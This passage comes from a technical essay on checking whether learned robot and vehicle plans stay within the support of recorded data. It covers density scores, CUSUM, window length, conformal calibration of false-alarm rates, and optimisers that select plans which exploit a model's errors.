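| 10 | −4.90 | 12.3 |
| 100 | −1.39 | 3.9 |
| 1,000 | −1.04 | 1.2 |

Lu and colleagues ran into this problem even with short windows. SAGE's performance could decline when it averaged over 20 or more steps, and they suggest that averaging hid brief impossible stretches. They also mention that prediction errors accumulating over longer windows could be a cause.

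One remedy is to check the lowest-scoring step or short window as well as the total. The threshold still has to account for the plan's length, because the lowest of 1,000 ordinary scores is usually lower than the lowest of ten. The lowest score also doesn't help when no single step is unusual.

### Ordinary density, extraordinary plan

A delivery cart strays a little from its intended course at every step. Suppose the recorded deviations are independent and follow a standard normal distribution, and we measure them in standard deviations. The log density of 100 deviations $x_1,\dots,x_{100}$ is

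$$-50\ln(2\pi)-\frac12\sum_{t=1}^{100}x_t^2 .$$

On average the squares add up to 100, so the expected log density is $-141.9$. A plan in which every deviation equals $+1$ has exactly this log density, because its squares also add up to 100. But its deviations add up to 100 too, while the sum for recorded runs has mean 0 and standard deviation 10. A sum that large would occur by chance about once in $10^{23}$ runs.

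A better density model can't fix this, because the density in the example is already exact. The formula depends only on the sizes of the deviations, not their signs. Whether the plan is dangerous depends on what the deviations do. If they push the cart sideways, it ends up far off the path, and a check that includes its position would detect this. If they are errors in a sensor that nobody reads until the end, a check on a state that omits their running total would not detect them.

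A test that rejects only low densities can also make the opposite mistake by accepting a plan with no deviation, which has the highest possible log density, $-91.9$. That is about seven standard deviations above the average, so almost no recording comes close to it. A typicality test, which also rejects unusually high densities, would reject this plan but still accept the one with every deviation at $+1$.

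In 2018, Nalisnick and colleagues found a similar problem in image models. Models trained on photographs of animals and vehicles gave higher densities to pictures of house numbers, which were not in their training data, than to photographs like those they were trained on. A model of robot trajectories could plausibly make the same error with plans in which the robot stands still, because a plan with little movement is easy to predict.

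Conditional densities raise a further difficulty. A driving model gives the density of a plan in a particular scene, and these densities have to integrate to 1 over all plans, however strange the scene is. Some plan will therefore look probable even if the network has never encountered anything similar. Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020), in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, illustrate this with an unfamiliar scene in which two of three models each prefer a different catastrophic plan. They train several density models, use the variance of the log densities as a warning sign, and choose the plan with the best worst-case score:

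$$\tau^*=\arg\max_\tau\min_k\log q_k(\tau\mid\phi).$$

On recordings of real traffic in Boston, this reduced the average distance between predicted and actual positions from 3.64 to 3.29 metres compared with a single deep imitative model. Using the most optimistic model instead of the least optimistic gave 3.53 metres, so pessimism accounts for only part of the gain. The method can't help when all the models make the same mistake. If they all treat the deviations in the cart example as independent, they will all give the drifting plan an ordinary score and the variance will be low.

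### Anomalies that only appear over time

A detector can look for patterns across steps directly. A simple example is CUSUM, a method from industrial quality control that keeps a running total of deviations:

$$C_t=\max(0,\;C_{t-1}+x_t-k).$$

With $k=0.5$, the total rises by 0.5 at every step of the drifting plan and reaches 5 after ten steps. When the deviations have random signs, the negative ones keep pulling the total back towards zero. CUSUM catches this drift because its designer knew to look for a shift in the average. It would miss deviations that alternate between $+1$ and $-1$, which are just as regular and could make a machine vibrate.

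*Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that earlier benchmarks left out disturbances that are correlated from one time step to the next, which real robots such as drones are likely to face. An attacker could also use such disturbances, since each disturbed observation can look normal by itself. The paper's detector, DEXTER, treats the observations as time series and passes features of them to isolation forests, which flag points that a few random splits can separate from the rest. When the anomalies were minor, DEXTER generally did better than PEDM, a detector aimed at disturbances visible in a single step, but PEDM did better when they were severe. The paper recommends using both kinds of detector together.

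Later results also favour a combination. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares these detectors with simpler ones, including CUSUM and ensemble disagreement. Two tests broke the usual correlations in the data, and a third changed the scale of the dynamics. A different detector came first in each, with scores of 0.96, 0.93 and 0.92, where 1 is perfect. The detector that came first in the first test scored only 0.73 in the third.

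These detectors examine observations as they arrive. They can also examine a plan, but this is less informative because the planned states come from a learned model and may not show the drift, as with the cart on the sloping path.

### Memorised routes and local judgements

A sequence model that has memorised its recordings gives those sequences high scores and everything else very low ones, so it rejects sound new combinations. A model that scores only short pieces accepts sound combinations but also incoherent ones. In the haulage log, the first model rejects A–J–D whether or not there is a low bridge, and the second accepts it either way.

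Fitting the log more accurately doesn't resolve this. The true probability of A–J–D under the logging policy is zero, so a perfect density model assigns it zero probability, as the memorising model does. In the log of 30 coin tosses, a perfect model assigns the same probability to all of the roughly one billion possible sequences, while a memorising model rejects nearly all of them. It therefore matters whether a model rejects a combination because the logging policy would never produce it or only because the dataset doesn't contain it.

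The restoration gap also has this problem because it depends on a network. Lee and colleagues expect a diffusion model to restore sound plans because such models can join familiar pieces. But some standard networks mostly reproduce their recordings when data are scarce, as described in the previous section. Such a network would probably turn A–J–D into A–J–B or C–J–D, and the large gap would reflect this tendency more than any fault in the plan. A network with a short receptive field would probably leave the route unchanged, whether or not there was a bridge.

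### Finding out which error a model makes

The first check is to compare the model's scores on held-out recordings with its scores on the training data. If the held-out scores are much lower, the model has at least partly memorised the training data. Similar scores are less informative than they seem, because the held-out recordings come from the same logging policy and also contain no trip from A to D.

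Splicing recordings is a more direct test. Take two recordings that pass through the same state, with first halves $a$ and $a'$, and let $b$ be the second half that originally followed $a$. Then compute

$$\Delta=\log p(b\mid a)-\log p(b\mid a').$$

If $\Delta$ is close to zero for all such pairs, the model ignores where the plan came from. The two logs give different results for three kinds of model:

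| Model | $\Delta$ in the coin-toss log | $\Delta$ in the haulage log |
|---|---|---|
| Exact density | 0 | Infinite |
| Memorises recordings | Usually very large | Infinite |
| Uses only the current state | 0 | 0 |

A tester can detect memorising with the coin tosses and a local model with the haulage log. Neither log alone can distinguish all three models, so the tester needs both independent choices and choices that depend on the distant past.

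Two recordings of real robots rarely contain exactly the same state, so splicing them usually leaves a small jump at the join. A model might give the spliced trajectory a low score only because of that jump. Inserting a jump of the same size into an otherwise unaltered recording shows how much of the drop in score comes from the jump.

Looking inside a network gives less conclusive evidence. Janner found two patterns of attention in a Trajectory Transformer trained on the hopping robot. In one, predictions depended mainly on the previous step, and in the other, they drew on the same coordinate at several earlier steps. The second pattern shows that the network had access to more than the latest state, but not that it would lower the score of a plan whose early and late parts don't fit together.

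Finally, testing the model requires running the spliced plans in a simulator or a supervised trial. The model should accept the plans that succeed and reject those that fail even though each of their transitions is familiar. Evaluators can construct such failures deliberately, as in the grid where a hidden rule sets the goal's location based on the first steps. Results from one task may not carry over to another, because the same network can memorise a small dataset and generalise from a large one.

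## What a support check on plans needs

The failures described so far suggest what a check on a whole plan has to include:

1. The state must contain whatever part of the past affects what happens next, or the check must test windows of consecutive steps as long as the system's memory. Otherwise it can accept a plan for a tall lorry on evidence that comes from low ones.
2. The check must test transitions and joins as well as states, or it will accept a jump through a wall from one familiar position to another.
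3. It must look ahead, as Lyapunov density models do, or a familiar step can lead to a state where every action is unfamiliar.
4. It must limit accumulated departure. This includes the growing gap between prediction and reality, and small deviations that add up in one direction. Otherwise a delivery cart can leave its path while every predicted state is in the middle of it.
5. It must run again after each real observation, because the real state may have left the data even though the predicted one did not.

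*Pixels to Proofs* (Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner for camera-guided robots that has most of these parts. Its state combines a compressed description of the current image with differences from earlier images, so it reflects motion as well as position. For each step, the planner computes a region that should contain the learned model's error. It then computes every state the robot could reach if the errors stay within those regions. This set, called the reachable tube, must contain only familiar states and none that a classifier marks as unsafe. The tube accounts for accumulated errors, and a feedback controller keeps it narrow by steering the robot back towards the plan. The familiarity test covers only states, although the size of the error region also depends on the action.

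### How long the window should be

A window has to reach back to an observation that reveals whatever still matters. In the haulage log, this is the lorry's starting point.

When effects fade, a designer can calculate how long the window needs to be. If a patient takes 10 mg of the drug from the earlier example every day, the level in the body approaches 50 mg. Doses taken before an 18-day window contribute at most $50\times0.8^{18}$, or about 0.9 mg.

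The amount of data needed grows quickly with the length of the window. In the coin-toss example, 10,000 runs were enough to cover windows of ten choices, but the same coverage for windows of 20 takes about ten million. A good summary of the past is therefore better than a long window. In the drug example, a single running total can replace the full 18-day history.

Windows must also overlap. If a check tests steps 1 to 10 and then steps 11 to 20, it never tests steps 10 and 11 together. Moving the window forward one step at a time closes this gap.

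If adding an earlier step improves the model's predictions on held-out data, the window is too short. But the window may be too short even if the predictions don't improve. For example, every lorry in the haulage log arrives safely, so knowing where a lorry started can't improve the prediction that it will arrive. So the designer also has to know something about how the system works.

### False alarms over a whole plan

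Suppose a check wrongly flags 1% of sound steps. If these false alarms are independent, a sound plan of 100 steps passes with probability $0.99^{100}=0.366$. The check would therefore reject 63.4% of such plans, and its operators would probably soon switch it off.

The simplest correction uses the union bound: the probability of at least one of several events is at most the sum of their probabilities. To keep the chance of any false alarm over 100 steps to at most 5%, we allow each step a false-alarm rate of 0.05%. This works regardless of how the steps depend on each other, but it can make the thresholds too loose. If false alarms are independent, the chance of at least one is 4.9%. If they always occur together, because an odd recording tends to be odd throughout, the chance is only 0.05%. The check could then be much stricter, and catch more bad plans, without exceeding 5%.

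False alarms from different tests also add up. A check that combines five tests with a false-alarm rate of 5% each may reject up to 25% of sound plans.

### One score for each trajectory

Conformal prediction avoids the union bound by setting one threshold for whole trajectories. It needs a single score per trajectory, such as the highest model uncertainty at any step. A sequence score would also do. We set aside $n$ sound recordings that played no part in training, compute their scores and sort them. For a false-alarm rate of $\delta$, the threshold is the $p$-th smallest score, where

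$$p=\lceil (n+1)(1-\delta)\rceil .$$

With 199 recordings and a rate of 5%, the threshold is the 190th smallest score. A new trajectory from the same source adds a 200th score, which is equally likely to have any rank among the 200. It exceeds the threshold only if it is one of the ten highest, which has a probability of 10/200, or 5%.

This argument assumes that the trajectories are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them wouldn't change their joint distribution. The model doesn't have to be accurate, and the steps within a trajectory don't have to be independent. The 5% is an average over possible sets of recordings. For a particular set of 199, the actual false-alarm rate typically differs from 5% by about 1.5 percentage points.

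Steps from the same trajectory usually aren't exchangeable, so Seo and colleagues calibrate their uncertainty threshold on whole trajectories. They score each trajectory by a high quantile of its step uncertainties instead of the maximum, so a few steps of a familiar trajectory can exceed the threshold. *Barrier Function Conformal Safety Clearance Certification with CVaR for Driving Trajectory Selection* (2026) uses entire driving sessions as its units because plans from the same session are related.

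We must also score plans and recordings the same way. A plan contains predicted states, so we should replay the recorded actions through the model and score the resulting predictions. Scoring the recorded states would leave out the model's errors.

A threshold set from recordings of sound plans limits how many sound plans the check rejects, but limiting how many bad plans it accepts requires recordings of failures. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) uses recordings in which a robot spilled a bottle. It scores the actions that led to each spill by the highest spill probability the model predicted for them, then sets the threshold so that a chosen share of such action sequences would trigger a fallback controller. Few designers will have enough recordings of serious accidents to do the same.

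### Per-step bounds and weighted steps

*Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2022) uses the union bound to steer robots around pedestrians. A network predicts each pedestrian's position at every future step, and conformal prediction sets a radius around each prediction. The planner keeps the robot outside these circles.

In their first simulation, the plans had 20 steps and a total failure limit of 5%. The circles contained the pedestrians at every step in 498 of 500 test trajectories, or 99.6%, so they were larger than a 95% guarantee required. Planning again after each observation reduced the average penalty on the robot's movements from 414 to 367.1, because new short-range predictions replaced old long-range ones.

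In the second simulation, a car had to cross an intersection with four pedestrians. The circles for distant steps were so large that no plan for the whole 30-second drive was acceptable. When it replanned, the car came closer than the safety distance in one of 100 runs. The one-step circles held 99.985% of the time, above the required 99.83%.

The union bound also needs more data. A 5% threshold on one score per trajectory needs at least 19 recordings, while a 0.05% threshold for each step needs at least 1,999. With fewer recordings, $p$ exceeds $n$ and the threshold is infinite.

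A single threshold on the largest error has a different weakness. Prediction errors usually grow with time, so the last steps determine the threshold, and the circle around the first prediction is as large as the circle around the last. Cleaveland, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction Regions for Time Series using Linear Complementarity Programming*, therefore give each step a weight $w_t$ and use the score

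$$R=\max_t\; w_t\,\|y_t-\hat y_t\|,$$

where $y_t$ is the real position and $\hat y_t$ the predicted one. If the threshold for $R$ is $C$, the radius at step $t$ is $C/w_t$. Early steps get large weights and therefore small circles. The researchers fit the weights on one part of the calibration data and compute $C$ from the rest. If they used the same recordings for both, those recordings would no longer be exchangeable with a new one.

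With a target of 95%, the weighted circles contained the whole path of a simulated pedestrian 95.6% of the time, compared with 99.45% for the union bound. For the altitude of a simulated F-16 fighter jet, the figures were 95.3% and 99.3%. The weighted regions were smaller than the union bound's in both cases, especially for the pedestrians, whose prediction errors were sometimes very large. Weights could also combine the different parts of a support check. If we rescale each test's result and take the worst, one threshold controls the false-alarm rate for all of them.

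### A planner searches for the check's mistakes

Conformal guarantees apply to a new trajectory from the same source as the calibration data. A planner picks the candidate with the best predicted result among those that pass the check. The calibration trajectories weren't selected this way, so the chosen plan isn't exchangeable with them. Planners use conformal thresholds anyway. *DoublyAware* (2025), a method for humanoid robots, applies one to candidates that the planner optimises.

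Suppose a search produces 1,000 bad candidates, each with a 1% chance of passing the check. About ten will pass, and if the chances are independent, the probability that none passes is about 0.004%. If the model's errors give the passing candidates higher predicted scores than any sound plan, the planner will choose one of them. The cross-entropy planners that Tian and colleagues studied consider 9,000 candidates per search. If the check ran inside such a search, later rounds would also concentrate on candidates similar to those that had already passed.

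Thind, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Selected-Risk Calibration for Feasibility at Returned Decisions*, give a simple example of how badly this can go. A decision consists of two numbers between 0 and 1, $u$ and $v$, and is allowed if $u+v\le1$. The learned model ignores $u$ and accepts any $v$ up to 1. Its error at a random point is $u$, so a safety margin of 0.9 covers 90% of random points and limits $v$ to 0.1. An optimiser set to make both numbers large then returns $u=1$ and $v=0.1$, which add up to 1.1 and break the rule. A margin of 0.99 still fails, because the optimiser returns $u=1$ and $v=0.01$.

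The researchers also tested learned models of two chemical processes and a water network. Without a margin, between 36.6% and 50.7% of the optimiser's decisions violated a real constraint, depending on the system. Adding a conformal margin that covered about 90% of random inputs only reduced this to between 35.2% and 48.5%. In a further test on the chemical processes, the margin covered as few as 17% of the chosen decisions. In almost every run, it covered a larger share of random points that were just as close to the boundary of the accepted region. The low coverage was therefore mainly due to how the optimiser chose its decisions, not to a general weakness of the model near the boundary.

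Their remedy is to calibrate on the decisions the optimiser returns. They give it 300 randomly drawn objectives and check every solution against the real constraint. If at most 19 solutions violate it, they certify that the violation rate is no higher than 12%. They tested 22 certified margins on new objectives, and none had a violation rate above 5%. The eight rejected margins that they tested had rates between 13% and 20%.

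These examples were single decisions, but the principle also applies to plans. The driving method that calibrates on whole sessions applies it by using the same procedure to select trajectories in calibration and deployment. For other planners, engineers can run the chosen plans in a trustworthy simulator or under supervision and count the failures. The result applies only to that planner and to tasks like those in the test. Strong guarantees also need many trials. It takes about 30,000 trials without a failure to show with 95% confidence that fewer than one chosen plan in 10,000 fails.

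### When a new policy changes the data

If the new policy overlaps enough with the old one, we can reweight the calibration data. Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Calibrated for Which Policy?*, tested this with 192 recorded transitions of a real robot arm and a model they left unchanged. They made large movements more common than in the calibration data. Regions that should have contained the next state 90% of the time then did so only 55.0% of the time. Weighting each calibration example by how much more common it had become raised coverage to 90.9%, but 500 weighted examples then gave only as much information as about 73 unweighted ones. Capping the weights raised that number to 125 but lowered coverage to 83.8%.

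Reweighting requires the new policy to stay within the support of the old data. The recorded variables must also be enough to keep the relationship between inputs and outcomes the same. An unrecorded lorry height violates this condition. Mittal and Gupta's guarantee covers only one step. Over a complete trajectory, the weights multiply and the curse of horizon applies again.

An optimiser's choices can make reweighting impossible even for one step. Thind and colleagues prove that when the learned constraint limits the optimiser, its decisions lie exactly on the boundary of the accepted region. A random calibration point has zero probability of falling on that boundary, so no finite weight can correct for the mismatch.

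Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, avoid this problem by limiting how far the new policy can move. They start with a policy $\pi_0$ whose risk is acceptable and an optimised policy $\pi$, and use

$$\pi^{(\beta)}(a\mid x)\;\propto\;\min\{\pi(a\mid x),\;\beta\,\pi_0(a\mid x)\},$$

where $x$ is the situation and $a$ the action. A small $\beta$ gives nearly the safe policy, and a large one nearly the optimised policy. Starting from small values, the method increases $\beta$ until the risk estimated from the safe policy's data would exceed the limit. Choosing $\beta$ is part of the calibration, so the guarantee allows for it, with a small extra term that depends on how much one data point can change the result.

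In an experiment on designing molecule-like sequences without this control, over 80% of the proposals were soon infeasible. Moderately limiting the risk slightly improved the best result, probably because the system wasted fewer trials. The guarantee applies to the average risk over many situations and assumes that the kinds of situation don't change. If each action is a complete plan, $\beta$ limits the change in the probability of whole trajectories, which can leave little room to improve a long plan.

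A new policy can also change how other people behave. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, simulated a car whose movements affect a pedestrian's path. The car starts with a large safety radius and carries out its plan 1,000 times. The researchers calibrate a new radius $q$ on the pedestrian's paths, then add a margin because the next plan will change those paths again:

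$$r_{\text{next}}=q+\beta_T\,\|\pi_{\text{next}}-\pi\|_\infty .$$

The last factor is the largest change in the car's controls at any step, and $\beta_T$ bounds how far a change of one unit can shift the pedestrian. Coverage stayed at the 90% target with this margin while the radius shrank, but fell to near zero in the early rounds without it. In a second simulation, with quadcopters, leaving out the margin did little harm because the other aircraft had learned to avoid collisions. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) uses a similar offset to carry a threshold from one policy to the next.

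Cao and Bansal use whole trajectories to calibrate a ceiling for their filter's adjustable error radius. Their theorem limits the share of steps at which the error exceeds the radius, so a crash could still happen at one of the few steps the limit allows. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that another method that adapts its thresholds during operation guarantees only a long-run average.

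*Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) studies predictors that change the data they will later face. If this feedback is strong enough, with a sensitivity of at least 1 on the paper's scale, no method with a finite sample can guarantee useful coverage in every case, so the only safe prediction is one that allows every outcome.

### The lorry plan with and without its height

We can now run the completed check on the plan to send a tall lorry from A through J to D. If the log records height, the check rejects the plan before the lorry leaves A, because no tall lorry ever took the road from J to D. The rejection shows that the log has no evidence about tall lorries on that road, but it doesn't prove that there is a low bridge. The dispatcher can send someone to measure the clearance.

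If the log omits height, the result depends on how the lorries were assigned. In the original log, tall lorries start at A and low ones at C. Suppose instead that all the lorries start at A, and that dispatchers who can see their height send the tall ones to B and the low ones to D.

| Part of the check | Height recorded | Height missing, separate depots | Height missing, shared depot |
|---|---|---|---|
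| Each state and action | Fails at J | Passes | Passes |
| Transitions and joins | Fails at J | Passes | Passes |
| Familiar actions after arrival at D | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Accumulated prediction error | No data beyond J | Passes | Passes |
| New observation at J | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Window of three stops | Fails | Fails | Passes |

With separate depots, only the window detects the problem. Calibration can't replace it, because the lowest occupancy of any step is 1/2 in the plan and in every recorded trip, so no threshold on that score can separate them.

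With a shared depot, even a whole-trajectory support check doesn't prevent the tall lorry from hitting the bridge, because A–J–D makes up half of the log and the plan therefore passes.

A check on recorded variables depends only on the log, the plan and any new observations. If these are identical in two situations but only one has a low bridge, the check returns the same result in both, so it either accepts a plan that ends in a crash or rejects a safe one. A better density model or a longer window does not change this. A new observation helps only if it distinguishes the two situations in time. A height sensor at J would do that, but another reading of the lorry's position would not.

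Changes since the recordings cause the same problem, even if the log includes height. If resurfacing raised the road by ten centimetres last week, a lorry that used to fit under the bridge may now hit it, but the log will not reflect the change.
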